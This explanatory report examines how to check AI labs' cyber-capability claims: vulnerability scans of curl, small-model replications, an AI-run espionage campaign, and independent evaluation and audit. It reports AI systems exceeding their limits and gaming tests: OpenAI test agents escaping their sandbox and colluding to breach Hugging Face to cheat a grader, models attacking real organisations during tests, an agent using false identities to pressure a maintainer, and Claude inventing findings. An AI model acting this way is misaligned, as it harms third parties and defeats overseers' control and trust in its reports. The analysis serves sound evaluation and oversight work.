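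"Confirmed" here meant that the model had reread the relevant code. By contrast, all 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had earlier reported to Mozilla were real. Most of Anthropic's early searches were for memory errors, which a standard tool detects automatically when the program runs. A model can filter out its own mistakes much more easily with such a tool than when it has to judge what the developers intended.

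Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including a dozen or more CVEs, and he saw no sign that Mythos was much better. Those fixes had left fewer easy flaws for Mythos to find, as he acknowledged, and he was judging from one scan of one unusually well-tested program. Weeks later, the curl team had 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, so the Mythos Preview scan had probably missed several.

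On September 15 an Anthropic researcher using the company's new OSS Scanner service reported a far more serious flaw, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours, rated it high severity and brought forward its next release. Stenberg (2026) notes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two flaws of that severity since 2021. The team thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult in practice, and a crash much more likely. Still, the discovery weakens the case for dismissing Anthropic's work on the basis of the May scan.

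In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers decided:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of 45 cases, the service identified a real problem in 41 (91%) and a vulnerability in 11%. The 91% is close to the rate on Anthropic's dashboard. The curl team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11% would have been somewhat higher a few months earlier. Both figures come from one project, and Stenberg does not know which model Anthropic used.

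The false alarms that once overwhelmed curl have nearly disappeared, according to Stenberg, but accurate reports of trivial problems are now a burden too. The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover. Counts of reported flaws don't include the work of handling reports, which falls mostly on maintainers, many of them volunteers.

### Whether smaller models can do the same

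Some sceptics accept that the flaws are real but doubt that Mythos Preview was needed to find them. The computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6, a model on public sale, with finding about 500 zero-days in open-source software. Finding such flaws was therefore not new in April. But the two totals are weak evidence of how the models compare, because a total also depends on how much code a laboratory searches and how much it spends.

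A more influential argument came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its researcher Stanislav Fort describes giving small, cheap models the code that contained the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models found the flaw in FreeBSD, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model identified the whole problem, a second identified most of it, and another classified the code as sound.

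AISLE had picked out the faulty function and told the models some facts about how the program used it, whereas Mythos Preview had started with the whole program. Fort acknowledges that the test did not measure whether small models could find the flaw on their own, but people who cited the result often left this out. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a forum essay, names Newport, Schneier and Gary Marcus among those who cited it.

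The difference matters because a search covers far more sound code than faulty code. After a reader's suggestion, AISLE showed six models the FreeBSD function before and after the fix. Each model saw each version three times. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, but a commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* worked out that they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected version.

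Suppose that a share π of a program's functions contain a flaw, and that a model flags a share *s* of the faulty functions and a share *f* of the sound ones. The share of its reports that are genuine is

π*s* ÷ (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

If one function in 1,000 is faulty and the model performs as it did in AISLE's test, flagging every faulty function (*s* = 1) and two-thirds of the sound ones (*f* = 2/3), only about 0.15% of its reports are genuine. In a program with 10,000 functions, it would report ten real flaws and more than 6,600 false ones. Even if *f* were 1%, about nine in ten reports would be false. On ordinary code, *f* is probably well below two-thirds, because the test used corrected functions, which still look a lot like the faulty ones. But a search still needs some way to reject false alarms, such as running the program to see whether it fails.

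One small model, GPT-OSS-120b, made no mistakes on either version of the function. But three runs on the corrected code are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 63%, and the model wrongly flagged a different piece of safe code in another of AISLE's tests.

The security company Semgrep gave several models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* reports that none found the flaw when given the whole file, and none found it reliably when given only the function. The models needed a precise description of how the flaw worked. Semgrep says AISLE's prompts supplied this, while Fort describes giving only background on the FreeBSD function. AISLE published its full transcripts, so readers can check what the prompts contained.

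AISLE then built a scanner around a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner could spot a kernel flaw more than 20 years old. This is closer to a real search, but AISLE first tested the scanner on flaws that AISLE or Mythos Preview had already found, so its engineers knew the right answers.

AISLE's stronger evidence is its record with maintainers. By autumn it had found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person, and Stenberg praised its tools and staff. Fort adds in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that a UC Berkeley tracker ranks the company first in three of eight categories of AI-found flaws. AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and skilled engineers who worked on curl for about a year. Its results show that finding serious flaws does not require Mythos Preview, but not that a small model could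 find them without such a team.

The sceptics' case is weaker on building exploits than on finding flaws. In AISLE's test, the small models could discuss how an attack on FreeBSD might work, but none reproduced the most inventive step of Mythos Preview's exploit, and AISLE never tried to run the alternatives they proposed. Schneier's statement that Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities may have been roughly true for curl, but it does not account for the 181 exploits against two in Anthropic's Firefox test, or for AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a company network.

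### Claims that others could check quickly

Some claims take days to check instead of months. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that future quantum computers could not forge. Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which for a 128-bit scheme would reduce the work of breaking it from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64.

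HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so Anthropic could publish everything at once without endangering anyone. The attack was a mathematical argument that any cryptographer could follow, and HAWK's designers were the people best placed to find a mistake in it and had every reason to look for one. Their withdrawal is therefore about the strongest confirmation the attack could receive. It does not show how much of the work the model did and how much the researcher did.

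As the PHP flaws show, flaws in live software can also be confirmed quickly. On October 21 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. The developers' response confirmed that the flaws were real and severe, and attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers soon showed that they were exploitable. But the fixes alone don't show whether the models found the flaws themselves or helped experts who already knew where to look.

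A ranking offers weaker confirmation. In June 2025 the security company XBOW announced that its AI system had reached first place in the US on HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward people for reporting flaws. XBOW's staff had checked its nearly 1,060 reports before submitting them. At the time, companies had fixed about 130 of the flaws and accepted about 300 further reports. Because outsiders decided which reports counted, the ranking is better evidence than a laboratory's own tally. However, the ranking rewards volume, and software can search many more websites than a person can. HackerOne later began to rank companies separately from individuals. By 2026 XBOW was testing other companies' models, and Anthropic quoted XBOW's description of Mythos Preview as a significant step up on a test of attacks on websites.

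### What makes a claim checkable

A claim is easiest to check when it names the software, the affected version and the public record of the fix. The maintainers' verdict matters more than the laboratory's, because they know what the program is supposed to do and bear the consequences if they are wrong. If the details have to stay secret for a while, the laboratory can publish a hash of them and set a firm publication date so that readers can check the claim later. This works only if the deadline also covers findings still in the laboratory's queue.

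A laboratory that gives a total should say whether the flaws were only reported or also confirmed, and out of how many reports. "We found 45 vulnerabilities in curl" and "curl's maintainers confirmed five of our 45 reports" describe the same scan. It also helps to know how much code the laboratory searched, how many runs it made and how many reports its staff discarded, since these determine what the search would cost someone else.

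Laboratories often claim that a model worked alone, or that it did better than an older one. Even a complete list of fixes is not enough to test either claim. To check whether the model worked alone, readers need the records of the runs, including every human instruction, which a laboratory could safely publish once users have installed the fix. A fair comparison with an older model requires both models to search the same code with the same scaffold and budget, and the maintainers to judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

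## Reports of real attacks and test accidents

AISI's simulated networks have no security staff, and a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show whether a model could use them to attack a real company. Evidence about attacks on real targets comes mainly from laboratories' reports of spies and criminals using their models, and from accidents in which a model attacked a real organisation during a test.

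### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes works for the Chinese state used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. It estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the "tactical work" independently.

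Anthropic based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the group's requests, but it did not publish the calculation or define a unit of work. The report includes two examples that list what Claude and the human operator each did and how long they took. The first three rows below are estimates based on these examples and Anthropic's description of the traffic. The last row is based on Anthropic's account of what the operators decided.

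| What is counted | Claude's share |
|---|---|
| Steps listed in the examples | 82% (9 of 11) and 88% (14 of 16) |
| Working time in the examples | 86–99% |
| Requests sent | Probably close to 100%, at several per second |
| Approvals to attack, to use stolen logins and to take data | 0% |

Counting steps gives a result within Anthropic's range, though the company may have used another method. But the number of steps depends on how finely someone divides the work. Counting requests is no better, because ordinary scanning software also sends thousands of them without any AI.

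None of these measures includes the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein also said that a person reviewed Claude's survey of each target before the attack went further. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. This estimate of the labour saved is more informative than the percentage.

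Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained logins that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

SC Media calculated that if "a handful" means three to five, the group broke into 10% to 17% of its targets. The targets may have had good defences, or the method may have worked poorly. There is no way to tell which without the success rate of a similar campaign run by people.

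Many security researchers objected that they could not check the report. It contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has entered their networks. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont added that the attackers' methods were all standard and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had actually sped up.

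The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic's report with one the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity also concluded that a China-linked group was using language models, but its report included indicators. The article also quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun had an interest in the argument because Meta released such models itself. His suspicion about Anthropic's motives also doesn't show that its facts were wrong.

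Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories, which could therefore check part of the account, though the public could not. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues hacking campaigns, now lists this campaign, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's description, so it adds little independent support.

### What Anthropic has published since

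Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. It finds that the method Anthropic described in 2025 has spread to criminals, political activists and other states' spies. In most of the hacking operations in the report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

This report is easier to check because it includes indicators of compromise and connects one Russian espionage operation to a method of stealing data that Microsoft had described in July. Microsoft's account supports the claim that these attacks happened, but it does not show how much of the work AI did. Anthropic also says that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in a theft of login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, which again raises the question of what Anthropic counts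 as work.

Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they do not show how often such attacks succeed. The hackers it found used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos or Fable, so the cases may understate what an attacker could do with the strongest models.

The size of a theft is not good evidence of how much the attackers used AI. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, in which the attackers held fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal said that the tool belonged to Binance, and argued that this was the only new part of the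 attack and that the other steps needed no AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026).

If Segal is right, the case shows that attackers can turn a company's own AI tools against it. It is not evidence that a model can plan and carry out a large theft. The espionage campaign did far less visible damage but is much better evidence of what a model can do.

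### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that someone had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know whose agents they were or which model they used. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

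OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, the exploit-building exercises it later used for Astra. It had meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in software it hosted for them and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

The two companies' records are consistent. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that on July 20 its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation. This confirmation is unusually strong because Hugging Face had concluded that AI agents were responsible before it heard from OpenAI.

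According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to administrative control in several groups of machines. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

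They were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and they hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how OpenAI scored the answers. They already had a way to work out the flags but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI was not using such a grader, so they could simply have submitted the flags.

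About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, with its hacking safeguards switched off. One Sol agent ran commands on a Hugging Face server by reproducing a method another agent had used. The breach is therefore weaker evidence about the model customers can buy than about the internal one.

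It is also evidence about a large group of agents, not about a typical one. Suppose each agent had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way in. If 1,200 agents tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%.

The agents shared their discoveries, so all of them could use what one agent found. Wijk and colleagues found that a single agent had discovered both the first working credentials and the first useful flaw in Hugging Face's systems. They also concluded that the group reached some goals that no member could have reached alone. A benchmark that tests agents one at a time would not measure this ability, but an attacker with enough money could use it.

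### How well Hugging Face was defended

OpenAI writes that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". Hugging Face's account suggests the target was less hardened than that. The attack began in the part of its systems that processes datasets from outsiders, which the company describes as an especially exposed part of AI platforms. The agents also used credentials that people had accidentally left on the public internet.

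Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, did detect the break-in. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. This suggests that its response was slower before.

Most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process at OpenAI probably shut them down. Some of those still running noticed they had lost access and waited. The breach therefore shows that agents could break into a monitored company and stay there for about two days, but it is little evidence of how they would do against defenders actively trying to remove them.

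The investigation by METR and Redwood does not establish how much of Hugging Face the agents controlled, because its agreed scope excluded the extent of the breach. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

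Even with these limits, the breach settles part of the dispute over the 2025 espionage report. In 2025 people chose the targets and approved each attack, while in July 2026 the agents did both. Fortune (2026) called the breach "the first significant autonomous AI hack". An investigator, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot. Both descriptions are fair if "autonomous" means that no human directed the attack, not that one agent could have carried it out alone.

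### Test mistakes at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The company Irregular had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic had left the environments connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

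In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them, a security company's system. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

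Anthropic said the techniques were basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, and it found that Claude had used no complex vulnerabilities. The incidents are therefore much weaker evidence of hacking skill than the Hugging Face breach. They do show that models could work without help for a long time, since each run involved 10 to 34 hours of activity. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the attacks.

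Meta disclosed a similar accident on August 5. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that another configuration mistake by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had altered the victim's internal systems. Meta has published much less than OpenAI or Anthropic, so outsiders cannot judge how difficult the attack was.

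In a letter to Meta about this incident, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that the model had "conducted an autonomous attack". Irregular told Reuters that the incident involved neither an escape from the test environment nor "a sophisticated cyber action". These statements can both be true, because a model can carry out an easy attack without a person directing it. Irregular's description may be accurate, but the company was also defending its own work, because its mistake had made the accident possible.

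### AISI's test on the open internet

Unlike Anthropic and Meta, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the scope of the test.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are less reliable than they look because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that agent had left behind.

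In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents had caused real harm, but it noted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

This incident is slight evidence against the models' hacking ability, because their most ambitious attempts failed. It is more worrying as evidence of what they will attempt. AISI cautions that it observed few events and that the conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution.

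### Missing failures and missing successes

Laboratories have less reason to invent these accidents than to inflate a benchmark score. The disclosures exposed poor security and led a group of state attorneys general to ask OpenAI to preserve its documents. Platformer noted that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail. But an embarrassing disclosure can promote a product. In its first statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI described the breach as "involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

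A larger problem is that nobody knows how many attempts failed. Claude presumably never came across a real company in most of the 141,006 runs, so the six cases, about one in 23,500, don't give its success rate against real companies. The Hugging Face breach doesn't give a success rate either, because most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the attack, and nobody has repeated the conditions to see how often a breach would follow.

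Some successes are probably missing too. Anthropic's first search overlooked a group of records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incidents as serious. If a laboratory has not searched this widely, its lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that none occurred. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers misbehaving in various ways, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

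In the accidents at all four laboratories and institutes, the models were running under test conditions, and testers at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it does not weaken the evidence of the models' ability, because a model that declines to attack may still be able to.

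Repeating an incident under controlled conditions can show how often a model behaves that way, which a single incident can't show. Anthropic built a simulation based on the Mythos 5 accident and found that the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures measure the models' tendency to take such actions more than their skill, and the models may behave differently outside a simulation.

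Reruns also changed Anthropic's view of its internal research model. In the original incident, the model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and Anthropic first presented this as an encouraging sign. When researchers restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

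## What an independent evaluation needs

Anthropic could restart its research model from the middle of an old transcript because it owned the model and had kept the records. Outside testers can do this only if the laboratory lets them. What they can establish therefore depends on their access, who pays them and whether they can publish their findings.

### Who tests from outside, and who pays

| Tester | Type of body | Main funding | Usual access |
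|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British government institute | Taxpayers | Some models before release, often without safeguards |
| CAISI | US government body within NIST | Taxpayers | Models that laboratories agree to share |
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations | Some unreleased models, raw reasoning and internal records |
| Irregular | Company | Its clients | Some models before release |
| Epoch AI | Research institute | Grants and commissions | Mostly models already on sale |

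The two government bodies need the laboratories' cooperation, though not their money. OpenAI has testing partnerships with both, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the US government access to their models for national security purposes.

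METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR says it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large numbers of free tokens from the companies. Thieves who stole one of its access keys in March used up about $600,000 worth of credits that a laboratory had given it. AISI also donates to METR, so two of the most cited outside testers are not entirely separate.

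Irregular works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as with governments, according to Axios, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Epoch AI has had a different conflict of interest, because OpenAI funded the creation of Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and could see most of the problems.

### What METR could publish about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a cooperative laboratory can share and how much control it can keep. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. It also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its own scaffold, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire.

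METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". METR's reassuring conclusion relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been alarming and confidential, OpenAI could have stopped METR from reporting what they implied. Under such terms, readers of a favourable report cannot tell whether the laboratory would have blocked a critical one.

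Access to staff and documents can reveal things that testing a model cannot. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless, since a model trained that way might learn to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised its report.

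METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one by the time it published the review.

### Ten requirements

Each of the following requirements prevents a particular way for a test to mislead.

1. Test the released checkpoint. Otherwise the result may describe a model that nobody can buy. The result should also lapse when the laboratory changes the model.
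2. Remove the safeguards when testing for danger. A model that refuses to attack scores the same as one that can't. Buyers need a separate test of the version on sale, with its safeguards on.
3. Use unpublished tasks, so that a model cannot succeed by remembering the answers.
4. Allow an adequate budget and a good scaffold. A low token cap would have hidden every success on AISI's range The Last Ones. METR's checklist asks the laboratory to confirm that outside testers can get performance comparable to the best it has seen internally.
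5. Do enough runs to distinguish ability from luck.
6. Review the transcripts, to catch cheating and mistakes by the grader.
7. Run the previous model and human experts in the same set-up. Without the older model, readers may credit the new one with the effect of a better scaffold. Without the experts, they can't tell how hard the tasks are.
8. Include realistic defences in hacking tests. An attack that works on an unguarded network may fail as soon as someone notices it.
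9. Report all the results. If a laboratory runs ten tests and publishes the best two, both figures can be accurate and the overall picture false.
10. Let the testers publish without the laboratory's approval of their conclusions. Otherwise the public may see only the favourable evaluations.

Laboratories accept part of this list. OpenAI says an assessment should disclose the system tested, its tools and scaffold, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results.

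Governments have also begun to agree on methods. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out good practice on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that testers who keep adjusting their prompts to suit a particular test may overstate what the model can do, so they should record each change and its effect. However, the guidance does not cover problems specific to testing agents, such as the design of scaffolds and isolated test environments, which matter most for claims about hacking and coding.

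### How many runs are enough

A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten runs in a row about 6% of the time, so ten failures are not conclusive. The earlier formula for undetected cheating also works here. After *n* independent runs without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at one-sided 95% confidence.

| Runs without a success | Highest compatible success rate |
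|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a 5% chance of breaking into each company may be too high, because an attacker who tried 100 similar companies would expect to break into five.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when they all use the same network. If the network contains one serious mistake, every run may find it, and if it contains none, every run may fail. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of runs:

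*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Here *N* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number on each network, and ρ measures how similar the results on one network are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, 60 runs spread over six networks count as about 11 independent runs, and if all 60 failed, the true success rate on networks of that kind could still be as high as about 24%. The same 60 runs spread over 20 networks count as 30, which lowers that limit to about 10%. Adding networks therefore lowers the limit more than repeating runs on the same ones.

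Comparing two models takes more runs than most published tests include. If the old model's true success rate is 20% and the new one's is 50%, testers need about 40 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

### Testing a claim about hacking

If a laboratory announces that "this model can break into a defended company network without help", the testers should define almost every word of that claim before the first run.

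| Words in the claim | What the test should specify |
|---|---|
| "This model" | The released checkpoint, without safeguards, in the best scaffold available |
| "Can" | A success rate, and a maximum cost per attempt |
| "Break into" | Start outside the network with no login details, and copy a marked file that only administrators can open |
| "Defended" | Updated software, working endpoint protection, and security staff who can shut out an intruder and do not know when attacks will come |
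| "Company network" | 20 networks set up by different people, with simulated employees, cloud services and no planted route |
| "Without help" | One instruction at the start, with no hints or human messages afterwards |

The budget depends on which attacker the test is meant to represent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that testers should describe the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time in advance. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers register before a trial. Describing the attacker first prevents testers from changing the attacker's assumed budget after they see the result.

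A limit of $1,000 per attempt would be reasonable for a criminal group of moderate means. That is more than twice the cost of GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy. With three attempts on each of the 20 networks, the new model's runs would cost at most $60,000. The previous model should get the same 60 attempts.

Professional attackers should also try some of the networks from the same starting point. If they get into all of them within a day, the networks were not well defended. If they never get in, the model's failure does not show that it is worse than an expert.

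The test should run on machines with no internet connection, because agents in several earlier tests attacked real organisations. Testers can supply local copies of the tools an attacker would normally download. They should decide beforehand how to count an interrupted run, like the one AISI had to leave out of GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero Energy. Reviewers should read the full record of every apparent success, plus a random sample of failures in case a fault in the test stopped the model.

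One genuine break-in would establish that the model can sometimes break in. Forty successes in 60 attempts would suggest a true rate between about 49% and 81%, if results on the same network are as similar as in the example above (ρ = 0.5). No successes would still be consistent with a true rate of 10%. That limit would hold only under the tested conditions, because a better scaffold or a richer attacker might succeed more often. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

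AISI's Zero Energy already meets several of these conditions. To test the claim fully, AISI would need more networks, each with security staff who respond to alerts.

### Testing a claim about coding

To test the claim that "this model can do a day's software work unaided", evaluators first have to decide whose day to use. METR timed people who were new to the code, but an employer usually wants to replace or help someone who knows it well. Evaluators could draw 100 tasks at random from finished work at 20 companies, including only tasks that took a developer who knew the code well between six and ten hours. The code should be private, so that it is unlikely to be in the models' training data. The draw should be random because evaluators otherwise tend to choose tasks with clear instructions that a program can grade.

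The agent should receive the same request and documents as the original developer. It may ask questions, and a person who knows the project answers them using only what the developer knew at the time. Nobody corrects the agent's work or picks the best of several attempts. Because this claim is about a product, the testers should leave the safeguards on and use a scaffold that customers can buy.

The agent's code would first have to pass the project's tests. Maintainers would then review it, mixed in with human work, without knowing who wrote what, as in METR's study. The agent and the human developers should each get one round of comments and a chance to revise, which the models in METR's study did not have.

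If the maintainers accept 60 of the agent's 100 changes and 75 of the developers' 100, the agent does 80% as well as the developers. The 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so even 100 tasks would give only a rough comparison. Similarities between tasks from the same company would make it even rougher.

Finding a fair human comparison is harder than it was a few years ago. Much of the companies' finished work was probably written with AI, so the testers would have to pay developers to do at least some of the tasks again without it. At eight hours each, 30 tasks would take 240 hours, and METR's trouble recruiting for its follow-up trial suggests that many developers would refuse. Comparing the new model with the previous one is much easier, since the previous model only has to do the same 100 tasks.

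To test a claim that an agent works "unaided", the testers should also record how often it reports that it has finished when it has not. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and reports failure on the rest saves a lot of supervision. If it reports success every time, someone has to check all of its work. The testers should record how long this checking takes and look again after a few months for bugs that the reviewers missed.

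### Auditors and resident evaluators

Even a tester with a perfect specification needs the laboratory's cooperation, and two proposals from 2026 focus on how to get it. One comes from a group led by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

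Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside experts to check laboratories' safety and security claims using non-public information, much as financial auditors check company accounts. They define four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for all leading AI developers.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. They recommend it as the next goal for the most advanced laboratories.
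- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

By this standard, no current audit can rule out that a laboratory has misled its auditor. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol seems closest to Level 1, since it relied on OpenAI's answers and scores.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and people who move between laboratories and auditing firms to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would stop a laboratory from seeking out the most lenient auditor. Another body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that would probably carry out such audits, so they have an interest in its success.

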